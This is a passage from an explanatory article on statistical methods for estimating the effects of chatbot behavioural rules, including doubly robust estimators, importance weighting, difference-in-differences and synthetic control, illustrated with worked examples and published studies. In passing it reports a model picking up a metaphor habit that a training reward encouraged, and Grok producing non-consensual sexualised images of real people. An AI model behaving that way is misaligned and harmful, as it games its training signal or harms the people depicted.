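V̂ = (1/n) Σ { r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × [rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] / μ̂(aᵢ | xᵢ) }.

Here μ̂ is the recorded or estimated logging probability. This is like correcting an LLM judge with a sample of human scores. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, so it is called doubly robust.

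The true value of the always-on policy is 65. Suppose the model predicts 70 instead of 80 for strong-school pupils, or someone recorded their probability of getting the rule as 0.25 instead of 0.2.

| Mistake | Direct method | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Probability only | 65 | 57 | 65 |
| Both | 60 | 57 | 64 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average product of the prediction error and the relative error in the probability. Here the prediction error is −10 and the relative error in the probability is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2. Their product is −2, and it applies to half the pupils, so the estimate is 1 point too low.

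The correction also reduces noise, because the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole scores. If the logging rule takes the target's action with probability p, weighting adds (1 − p)/p times the square of the weighted quantity to each record's variance. For strong-school pupils, (1 − p)/p is 4. Inverse propensity weighting therefore adds 4 × 80² = 25,600 for a score of 80, while the doubly robust estimator adds 4 × 10² = 400 for a prediction error of 10.

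*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) traces the technique back to work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman in 1976 and by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994. Dudík and colleagues applied it to policy evaluation and tested it on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they picked one possible label at random and revealed only whether it was correct, just as a log shows only the result of the action taken. Because they knew the probability of picking each label, both weighted estimators were right on average, and the doubly robust one varied less. The direct method was badly biased because its simple linear model fitted the data poorly.

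The correction can make estimates less accurate when it uses very few records. In Jin and Syrgkanis's news-summary benchmark, it reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.048 to 0.039 when the predictions came from 20,000 logs. When the predictions came only from the small randomised experiment, it nearly doubled the error, from 0.084 to 0.161. The experiment divided 100 to 800 outcomes among 20 models, so each model's correction used about 5 to 40 records, each with a weight of 20.

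None of these estimators removes hidden confounding.

### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these estimators to a real chatbot. Seven students talked to a health coach that could analyse their data, search the web and send emails, and they rated 280 of its 350 replies. The policies compared included always using a tool and never using one. Comparing those two is close to testing a behavioural rule such as "check the user's data before you answer".

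The software had not stored the probability that it would use a tool, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated it from the logs. Their estimates differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. They clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29 per cent of the weights.

Always using a tool had an estimated value of 0.304 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.524), and never using one had an estimated value of 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). These totals combine user satisfaction with a score for working tools and engagement, using weights that depend on the user's health literacy. When the two parts were reported separately, without those weights, never using a tool scored higher on both, with 0.328 against 0.229 for tools and engagement and −0.623 against −0.654 for satisfaction. The ranking therefore depends on how the researchers weighted the parts.

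Constant tool use also appeared to lower satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. Ozolcer and Bae sensibly take this as a warning that averages can hide harm to a subgroup. But the seven participants were split into four subgroups of one or two people each, so the result may reflect one person's taste. The estimates also concern single replies, and the researchers make no claim about long-run effects.

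### When the rule always applied

The health coach used tools in some replies and not in others, but most behavioural rules are part of a system prompt that every user gets, so the logs contain no conversations without them. This breaks the overlap condition in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026), which requires that any action the new policy might take in a given context also had a non-zero probability under the policy that produced the logs.

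Suppose the strong schools never had the hints rule. We still know that weak-school pupils average 50 with it. On a test scored from 0 to 100, strong-school pupils could average anything from 0 to 100 with it, so the value of the always-on policy lies between

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25 and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75.

The always-off value is still 60, so the effect could be anywhere from −35 to +15. If the rule had always been on for every pupil in both kinds of school, we could conclude from the logs only that the always-off value lies between 0 and 100.

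Software may produce a single number anyway. Plain inverse propensity weighting gives 25 for the always-on policy, because it in effect scores every strong-school pupil as 0. The self-normalised version gives 50, the average for weak schools alone. The direct method fills in whatever its model predicts for strong schools with the rule. Adding up the weights would reveal the problem, because they should total roughly 2,000, the number of pupils, but here they total 1,000.

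Teachers' judgement can narrow the range, as it can with hidden confounding. If they are confident that the rule would change strong-school scores by between −5 and +10 points, the always-on value lies between 60 and 67.5.

### Treating the reply as the action

Logs from a tutor without the hints rule may still help us evaluate the rule, because that tutor occasionally gives hints anyway. We can treat the reply as the action and give more weight to the logged replies that the rule would produce. This requires that the rule affects pupils only through the reply.

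In the earlier example of a single question about fractions, suppose that all the logs come from a tutor without the rule, and that the developer has regenerated replies with the rule to find out how often each kind of reply would occur.

| Reply | Share in the logs | Share with the rule | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hint | 10% | 60% | 6 | 70 |
| Vague hint | 10% | 30% | 3 | 50 |
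| Full answer | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 55 |

The estimated average with the rule is 0.1 × 6 × 70 + 0.1 × 3 × 50 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 55 = 62.5, which is correct, although no pupil in the logs had the rule.

Real replies don't come in three kinds, and hardly any long reply ever occurs twice. A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio for each token:

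w = Π π(token | text so far) / μ(token | text so far).

If the rule being evaluated makes each token of a 200-token reply 5 per cent more likely, the reply's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and if it makes each token 5 per cent less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. In a typical sample, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so a few records determine the result.

Longer conversations make the problem worse. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then roughly n × e^(−0.01T) for n conversations of T tokens each. Ten thousand conversations with one 200-token reply each would have an effective sample size of about 1,350. With three such replies per conversation it would be about 25, and with five it would be less than one. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level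 Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the same instability in training, where weights on tokens related to formatting varied widely shortly before a run on search tasks collapsed. It proposes weighting whole turns instead of single tokens.

Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal token probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate these weights. If the developer set the model to always choose the likeliest token, every reply but one has a logging probability of zero. Schweisthal and colleagues observe that even with some randomness, a model tends to vary its phrasing more than its approach, so the logs may contain fifty versions of the full answer and none that offers only a hint.

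*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on old logs to predict how an agent's environment responds, then uses it to simulate entire runs under the target policy. This method needs no weights, but its estimates are only as good as the simulation, much as the direct method's estimates depend on its predictions.

### Weighting prompts or similar replies

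If the developer ran several prompts and recorded the probability of each, it can compute the weights from those probabilities alone. Replies logged under a rule that was on for half the users get a weight of 2, however long they are. With many prompts, this estimate becomes noisy too, since a reply from a prompt that ran once in a thousand times gets a weight of 1,000.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, make use of the fact that different prompts can lead to similar text. Their method applies a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two texts are, and calculates weights for neighbourhoods of similar replies:

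w = π(neighbourhood | x) / μ(neighbourhood | x).

A logged reply such as "What denominator could both fractions share?" could then provide evidence about "Try finding a common denominator". Narrowing the neighbourhood leaves fewer logged replies inside it and makes the weights larger, but widening it mixes together replies that affect people differently, which biases the estimate.

The researchers tested this on film descriptions. A logging policy chose among 1,000 prompts, the open model Mistral-7B wrote a description, and a simulator trained on real film ratings supplied the reward. From 50,000 such records, the method learned to choose prompts that led to better descriptions than using no prompt. The improvement, averaged over 25 runs, was about five times that of other methods. In a separate test with purely artificial data and 1,000 actions, the method did better with 500 records than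 the other methods did with 8,000.

These experiments had no live users. The method also learns which prompt to choose for each user, which is a different task from estimating the effect of one fixed rule. A method can find a better prompt without accurately measuring how much better it is.

PolicyLift, a method from Schweisthal and colleagues, instead sorts replies into a small number of groups. It learns groups that predict the outcome and occur in every kind of context, which makes overlap more plausible. It then picks the most promising group for each context and samples replies from the old system until one falls in that group.

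Grouping replies can make a prediction wrong, as the fractions example shows. Half the hints in the logs are clear, so hints average 60. An evaluator who put all hints in one group would predict 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 55 = 59.5 with the rule. The correct figure is 62.5, because two thirds of the hints written under the rule are clear. But 59.5 is correct for a system that keeps the old prompt and redraws replies until 90 per cent are hints. PolicyLift deploys this kind of system, and Schweisthal and colleagues prove that an improvement calculated for groups then carries over to actual replies. Each hint takes five draws on average, because only a fifth of the old replies are hints. The grouped prediction would still be wrong for a developer who wants to know the effect of adding a line to the prompt.

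On the film benchmark, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 under the logging policy to 0.236. A version of Kiyohara and colleagues' method, which also used the logged prompts, reached 0.268. However, its standard error over five runs was 0.046, compared with 0.003 for PolicyLift. This variation matters because a developer with one set of logs gets only one run.

In a second test, on generated headlines, learned groups improved the reward by 0.048 and random groups by 0.040. The difference is well within the margins of error, so this test is weak evidence for or against the learned grouping. Learned groups clearly beat random ones on the films and on artificial data.

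### Matching old replies to new ones

Xiang and colleagues designed their method, OTROPE, to correct the bias that arises when people have scored only an older model's replies. It first converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, to weight the old replies so that they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. This needs no token probabilities. The final estimate is

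V̂ = average judge score for the new replies + Σ wᵢ × (human score − judge score for old reply i).

This estimator has the same form as the doubly robust estimator but uses transport weights instead of probability ratios. The old replies must cover every region of the embedding space where new replies fall, and the judge's error must be similar for similar replies.

In tests on two public collections of human preferences, the researchers estimated how often people would prefer one model's replies to those of its opponents. The table gives the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, when a weighted combination of small language models judged the replies.

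| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

OTROPE had the lowest average error in each case, but not always by a convincing margin. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across repeats, compared with 0.3 for the doubly robust method. The first two methods had to estimate their weights with a classifier because the models' token probabilities were unavailable.

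A change of behavioural rule could be harder for this method to evaluate than a change of model. An embedding might place "The common denominator is 12" and "The answer is 11/12" close together because they are about the same sum, although only the second states the answer. The judge's error could then differ sharply between replies with similar embeddings, which would break the second assumption. OTROPE also handles only single replies. The human scores in these tests measure which reply people preferred, not what happened to them afterwards.

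### Causal estimates from the wording of a prompt

*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses double machine learning to predict how a change in a prompt's wording would affect performance. The method, Causal Prompt Optimization, represents each question and each prompt as an embedding reduced to at most a few dozen numbers. Adjusting for the question should stop a prompt from looking good just because people used it on easy questions.

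To train the method for maths, the researchers ran 201 prompts on each of 185 problems, which gave 37,185 scores. They then tested how well it ranked prompts in cases it had not seen, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Task | Ordinary prediction | Causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Charts | 0.098 | 0.128 |
| Data analysis | 0.135 | 0.151 |

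The causal method did better on each task, but agreement stayed low. An agreement score of 0.061 corresponds to picking the better of two prompts about 53 per cent of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 52 per cent for ordinary prediction. On 300 new maths problems, the model solved 90.0 per cent with prompts found by the causal method and 89.3 per cent with those from the best rival, a difference of two problems.

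These tests also do not check the main claim. Every prompt ran on every problem, so no prompt had an easier set and there was no confounding to remove. The improvement must have come from something else. Perhaps subtracting each question's expected score makes the remaining pattern easier to learn. It would be more informative to test the method on logs in which people chose the prompts, and then check the estimates against a randomised trial.

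Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on the chart task dropped when they kept too many dimensions of the embeddings, and they suspect that a loss of overlap was the cause. Such a loss would be a danger in ordinary logs, because the more precisely we describe a prompt and a question, the fewer comparable cases exist. But every combination of prompt and question occurred in their data, so overfitting seems at least as likely an explanation.

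### Switching the rule off at random

The more dependable remedy is to create overlap in advance. A developer can switch the rule off at random in a small share of low-risk cases and record the probability each time. The developer then knows μ exactly, and randomisation rules out hidden confounding.

Suppose the hints rule is off for 2 per cent of 100,000 pupils doing ordinary homework. With a standard deviation of 15, the 95 per cent margin of error for the rule's effect is

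1.96 × 15 × √(1/2,000 + 1/98,000) ≈ 0.7 points.

An equally split trial would need about 7,800 pupils for the same precision and would take the rule away from 3,900 of them. Continuous randomisation takes the rule away from only 2,000, because its comparison group consists of pupils who would have had the rule anyway. It also keeps producing new data as the model and its users change.

The probability of switching the rule off can vary with the context. A developer might use 5 per cent for routine questions and 1 per cent for pupils who seem frustrated, and then weight the records without the rule by 20 and 100 respectively. The developer could later use the same logs to evaluate a policy that nobody had thought of when collecting them, such as switching the rule off only for routine questions.

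When the outcome is something like an exam score, the software needs to choose once per pupil whether the rule is on, as in a trial. If it instead tossed a fair coin before each of ten replies, the rule would be on throughout in only one conversation in 1,024, or about ten in 10,000.

Random switching measures a rule's effect only in conversations where the developer is willing to do it. If the developer won't randomly switch a crisis helpline instruction in conversations about suicide, the logs will still have no overlap for those conversations, and results from homework sessions can't be used to estimate the instruction's effect there.

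## Can the date of a rule change serve as an experiment?

If a developer adds a rule to the system prompt for every user on the same day, the logs contain no conversations without the rule after that day, but plenty from before it. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period as the comparator and estimates the rule's effect as

average outcome after − average outcome before.

This is right only if the average would have stayed the same without the rule.

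### Rules that follow a bad week

That assumption is especially doubtful when a developer adds a rule because something has just gone wrong. Suppose a tutoring company gets about 100 complaints a week. One week it gets 160, so it adds a rule that has no effect, and the next week it gets 105. The company will probably credit the rule with preventing 55 complaints, but complaints would have fallen anyway. An unusually bad week is partly bad luck, so the next week is usually closer to average, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If the correlation between one week's complaints and the next week's is 0.1, the week after one with 160 complaints will average 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 106.

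The company could leave the bad week out of its baseline, or check how quickly complaints fell after earlier spikes when it added no rule. If it has many products, it could toss a coin whenever one has a bad week to decide whether that product gets the rule now or a month later.

Chance also makes it hard to interpret changes in ratings between versions of an app. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the version then available. They called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. But 0.3 was also the average change between versions, so any above-average change counted as a shock. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two versions have 25 reviews each, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.34 stars. Average ratings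 based on thousands of reviews would vary much less, but the same cut-off applies to every version.

A version that gets unusually low ratings by chance also tends to be followed by a better-rated one, so chance could explain some of the rises and falls in the ratings. The study had no comparison app and did not follow individual users, and Munira and Manikonda acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of a new version from other influences. The reviews they studied show what dissatisfied users complain about, such as content filters, adverts and login problems, but not how any update affected users' wellbeing.

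Some rules respond to behaviour that has a lasting cause. OpenAI instructs its coding agent, Codex, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless they are clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models had started using these creatures in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded such metaphors. It retired that personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added the instruction.

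The spike in goblin mentions was not due to chance, so it probably would not have gone away by itself, but comparing dates could still mislead an evaluator. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of other replies. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired that personality and rose again with GPT-5.5, so a comparison spanning both events would mix their effects. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the Codex instruction helped, but it publishes a command that runs Codex without it. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction would measure its effect on the model's wording much better than comparing dates.

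### What else changes over time

A developer may also change the model or the interface on the day it adds a rule. Comparing outcomes before and after that date can then show at most the combined effect of everything that changed, as with the GPT-4o update.

The users may change too. Suppose a chatbot asks a follow-up question in reply to 50 per cent of distressed messages and 20 per cent of others. If the share of distressed messages falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the overall rate of follow-up questions falls from 38 to 29 per cent, although the chatbot treats each kind of message as before. An analyst can correct for this by recalculating the later rate with the earlier mix of messages, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 per cent, the same as the earlier rate.

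In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to weekly conversations between 110 people and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 over four weeks. When users expressed internal distress, such as negative feelings about themselves, the estimated probability of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week. The estimated probability that the chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by 3.7 points a week. The researchers detected no shift in the mix of users' messages, and the decline in questions persisted when they held that mix at its first-week values.

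People might still have described their distress differently in later weeks. Chu and colleagues could measure only one aspect of this, and it changed in a direction that would have hidden the decline rather than caused it. The chatbot also remembered earlier sessions, so it may have had fewer questions left to ask. The study therefore gives good evidence that the replies changed, but it does not establish why.

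The researchers were not studying a rule change, but their result shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. If a developer had added a rule that had no effect halfway through, follow-up questions would still have been about 17 points lower in the last two weeks than in the first two.

Gradual rollout causes a different problem because it makes a sudden effect look like a steady improvement. Suppose a rule adds 10 points to the outcome of each user who has it, and it reaches another quarter of users each week. The average rises by 2.5 points a week for four weeks. If the developer chose at random who got the rule first, it is better to compare users with and without the rule in the same week, as in any randomised trial.

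### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series allows for a trend that began before the rule. It fits the equation

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Postₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Postₜ + error,

where t is the week, t₀ is the week the rule begins, and Post is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the immediate jump relative to that trend, and β₃ is the change in slope. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) uses these terms to study activity on the programming site Stack Overflow before and after the release of ChatGPT.

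Suppose pupils average 60 on a weekly quiz in week 0 and improve by half a point each week. A rule begins in week 20, when the trend predicts 70, and they average 73. They then keep improving by half a point a week, so the rule's start coincides with a 3-point jump and no change in slope. Comparing the average of the 20 weeks before the rule with that of the first 20 weeks under it would give a difference of 77.75 − 64.75 = 13 points, but 10 of those points come from the existing trend.

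When a rule changes for every user at once, this method compares outcomes after the change with outcomes projected from the product's earlier data. The comparison is valid only if the projection is accurate and nothing else that affects outcomes changes at the same time.

Ordinary significance tests can make a jump look more certain than it is. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examines web page changes meant to attract visitors from ChatGPT. A regression on 47 weeks of data found that these visits jumped 1.82-fold relative to the trend (p = 0.001). Repeating the analysis as if the changes had happened on other dates within the first 26 weeks produced jumps of up to about 1.9-fold, and the p-value based on these placebo dates was 0.16. The paper calls its result suggestive, which seems right for such a volatile series.

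Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, used this method on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They compared posts from before and after August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newly released GPT-5, giving little warning. Before that date, the posts had slowly been growing more positive. Their tone changed little at first, but then slowly grew more negative.

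Many members disliked the new model and told the researchers so in interviews and a survey, so the update probably contributed. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the main analysis had no comparison forum and the way the researchers collected posts may have affected the trend. Between October and December 2025, they took up to 1,000 of the forum's highest-scoring posts and up to 1,000 of its newest, then added others by the same users. Older posts in the sample were therefore probably more likely to be popular than recent ones. If popular posts are more cheerful, the forum could seem to become gloomier even if its members' mood stayed the same. The update also replaced a whole model, so comparing posts from before and after it can't isolate the effect of any rule.

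The change in Mistral's chatbot in September 2026 was much sharper. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score the same 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface.

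| Mistral's judgments of presidential actions | 14 days before | 16 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of score, ignoring its sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Average confidence | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average length of comment, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |

Mistral's confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. The questions stayed the same and the other four configurations showed no similar lasting change, so something in Mistral's service almost certainly changed its answers. But Mistral doesn't state which model runs the new mode, so the model may have changed along with the interface. The date therefore identifies the effect of the whole switch on the chatbot's answers. Vasilyev did not measure any effect on people.

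### Difference-in-differences

A separate group that never got the rule can show how much outcomes would have changed anyway. Suppose one group of schools turns on the hints rule and its average score rises from 70 to 76. In the same period, the average in schools without the rule rises from 68 to 71. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(76 − 70) − (71 − 68) = 6 − 3 = +3.

The two groups may start at different levels, because a lasting difference such as school strength cancels out. But the comparison relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the rule. Under this assumption, the first group would have reached 73 without the rule. If those schools had just hired better teachers and would have reached 75 anyway, the rule's effect would be only 1 point.

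Analysts usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the rule began. An event-study plot shows the estimated gap between the groups for each week, relative to the gap in a baseline week just before the rule. The estimates should be close to zero before the rule and move away from zero afterwards only if the rule has an effect. Passing this test does not prove that the groups would have stayed parallel without the rule. If each earlier estimate has a margin of error of 3 points, the groups could be drifting apart by 1 point a month undetected, and in three months that drift would account for the whole +3.

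Change.org fully launched an AI tool for writing petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached Australia, which gave Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) a good setting for this method. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, they compared changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia, after checking that earlier trends had been parallel. They left out 26 weeks of testing before the launch because they didn't know which users had the tool then.

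Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110. Independent raters also found these petitions better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95 per cent range −6.4 to +1.3). The tool could have done some harm or none, but a large benefit is unlikely. Someone who judged it by the quality of the text would have reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers compared people by access, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. They estimate that only somewhat more than half of the petitions used the tool.

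Corpus and colleagues also compared the first and second petitions of people who wrote two. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25 per cent among those who had the tool only for the second petition, by 34 per cent among those who had it both times, and by 17 per cent (not a significant change) among those who never had it. They report the 25 per cent fall as a link between AI access and worse outcomes. However, second petitions did worse in general, which they attribute to regression to the mean, so this comparison adds little to the evidence from the four countries.

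### A comparison group when everyone gets the rule

Change.org left one country without its tool for a while. But when a developer gives a rule to every user at once, as when a companion app starts telling all its users to take a break after an hour, an evaluator has to look for people or systems that the rule could not have affected.

| Possible comparison | What it helps to rule out | Why it may fail |
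|---|---|---|
| Users who never chatted for an hour before the rule | News, holidays and most other changes to the app | Heavy users may have been on a different trend |
| Users of another app | Events that affect all companion users | Some may have just left the first app |
| The same weeks a year earlier | Seasonal changes | Anything new this year |
| The same model without the app's system prompt | Changes to the underlying model | It shows only how the model behaves |

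The last of these helped to explain a sudden change in xAI's chatbot, Grok. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Between late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the web rose from 33.2 to 71.0. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, it stayed at 24.8. The estimate is

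(71.0 − 33.2) − (24.8 − 24.8) = 37.8 points.

This suggests that the web product changed, not the underlying model. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company documented nothing, and Scarso and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The web ratings had ranged from 10 to 92 before the change, so the size of the increase is uncertain. By February 2026, the web version of a newer Grok model averaged 5.5, while its API version gave 75.0. Because the two versions can differ this much, an evaluator would need to measure both frequently to link a divergence to a particular date.

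Measuring human outcomes requires a comparison that involves people. ChatGPT's launch was open to everyone, so *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask questions that a language model can answer directly with control communities on the same site. Its regression gives each community its own baseline and each month its own effect, so a change across the whole site cancels out. The control communities must be unaffected by the launch, because if ChatGPT drew people away from all of Reddit equally, this method would find no effect.

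In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay, for all users at once. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts in Reddit communities about the app. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change but fell by 1 point across the same dates in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. The share also fell by 4 points after a different update in June 2023, so neither the season nor the release of an update explains the rise.

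Posts mentioning mental health concerns increased from 4 before the change to 63 after it, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of posts. But the number of posts per day also quadrupled, from 93 to 374, so different people may have been posting, including distressed users who had never posted before. If the original 93 posts a day had kept their rate of 0.13 per cent, a rate of 0.82 per cent among the additional posts would explain the whole increase. The change could well have distressed users, and many posts explicitly blamed it, but the percentages don't measure how much the mental health of Replika's users worsened. Replika also tightened its age checks, and De Freitas and colleagues concede that this part of their research cannot establish causation.

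A later change by the company would have made a better experiment. On March 24, 2023, it let people who had signed up before February 1 restore their old companions. Researchers could have surveyed these users and those who joined later, before and after March 24, and compared how each group's wellbeing changed.

A comparison group can itself change unexpectedly. On five of the 14 days before Mistral's switch, Vasilyev found that Claude Opus 5 gave unusually mild scores, for unknown reasons. Its average score size at the "high" effort setting was therefore about 2.53 before the switch, compared with about 2.81 afterwards. With Opus as the comparison, Mistral's change would be

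(2.50 − 3.20) − (2.81 − 2.53) = −0.98,

instead of −0.70. The extra 0.28 comes entirely from Claude's odd week, so it is better to use several comparison products and look at each one's daily results.

### Staggered adoption

When every group gets a rule but on different dates, the groups still waiting can serve as comparisons for those that already have it. Mistral, for example, moved accounts to its new interface in phases from September 14, so a researcher with accounts in several phases could have compared, on the same day, those that had switched with those that hadn't.

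For years, researchers commonly analysed such data with a single regression that gave each group its own baseline, each period its own effect and the rule one constant effect. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the rule's effect grows over time. Suppose two groups of schools would both average 50 every month without the rule, and the rule adds 2 points in its first month and 6 in its second.

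| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early schools (rule from month 2) | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| Late schools (rule from month 3) | 50 | 50 | 52 |

Between months 1 and 2, the early schools gain 2 points and the late schools gain nothing, so the estimate is +2, which is correct. Between months 2 and 3, the late schools gain 2 points when they get the rule, but the early schools gain 4 because the rule's effect on them is still growing. Using the early schools as the comparison group gives an estimate of 2 − 4 = −2. The standard regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero, although the rule helped in every month that any school had it.

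Newer methods avoid this error by comparing schools that have the rule only with schools that don't have it yet. In the example, they would use only the first comparison, which gives +2. They could not estimate the effect in month 3, because every school has the rule by then. For the same reason, Corpus and colleagues based their main estimates on the eleven weeks before Australia got the tool. Once everyone has a rule, researchers need further assumptions to estimate its longer-term effects from staggered dates.

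### Synthetic control

When a rule applies to a single product or country, no one comparison may have followed the same trend. Synthetic control builds one from a weighted average of several. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the analyst chooses them to match the product's results before the rule. The estimated effect in period t is then

Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ,

where Y₁ₜ is the product's outcome and wⱼ is the weight on comparison product j.

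| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (rule on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor with the new rule | 60 | 62 | 64 | 69 |
| Tutor A | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Tutor B | 70 | 73 | 76 | 79 |
| Half A, half B | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |

The average of A and B matches the first tutor exactly for three months, although neither resembles it on its own. The average predicts 66 for month 4, so the estimated effect is 3 points. A three-month match could easily be a coincidence, and a longer one would be more convincing.

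To judge whether an estimate could be due to chance, analysts pretend that each comparison product in turn got the rule, and repeat the calculation. If the real estimate is larger than the estimates for all 19 comparison products, the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. With only four comparison products, the p-value can't be lower than 1/5. This is a serious limit for rules that a company applies to all its users, because few chatbots are similar enough to serve as comparisons, and their developers may be adding their own rules.

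Corpus and colleagues used synthetic control to check that their results did not depend on Australia alone, and the results were consistent when they added New Zealand and India. They could not use difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions, because earlier trends in that number differed between countries, so they used a forecasting method related to synthetic control. The actual number was 354 below the forecast, with a 95 per cent range from 2,167 below to 1,263 above, so they found no clear effect.

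### State laws on chatbot reminders

State laws in the US are creating staggered rule changes. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. For users the operator knows are minors, it requires a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break.

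Researchers could compare changes among New York users with changes in states that had no such law yet. Since California's break reminders are for minors, they could also compare how the gap between minors and adults changed in California and elsewhere:

(change for minors − change for adults) in California − (change for minors − change for adults) in other states.

This removes the effects of events that affected all Californians equally, such as a local recession, or minors in every state equally, such as a new social media trend.

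If an operator gives the reminders to all its American users to keep its product simple, the other states are no longer a comparison group. A company might also comply early or late, so researchers would need to check what the chatbot does in each state instead of relying on the legal date. Both laws also require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company introduced the protocol and the reminders together, a difference between states would reflect their combined effect.

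Few people may see a reminder that appears after three hours, so its average effect across all users would be small, as in trials of rules that seldom apply. If 5 per cent of teenagers saw the reminder and it reduced their loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 640,000 teenagers in each. Operators could study the effect much more easily because they know which users had long conversations before the law took effect.

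Outside researchers also need data from before a change. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026) estimated that about 3 per cent of the public conversations in which Grok generated an image on X produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent. They began collecting data on February 19, 2026, about two months after xAI introduced image editing. Their figures can serve as a baseline for evaluating later safeguards, but can't show whether any earlier restriction reduced the abuse. They also cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity related to such images on three forums where people made them. To evaluate the next state's chatbot law, researchers would have to start surveying users in that state and in others before the law takes effect.

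## Can a cut-off score or a chance nudge stand in for randomisation?

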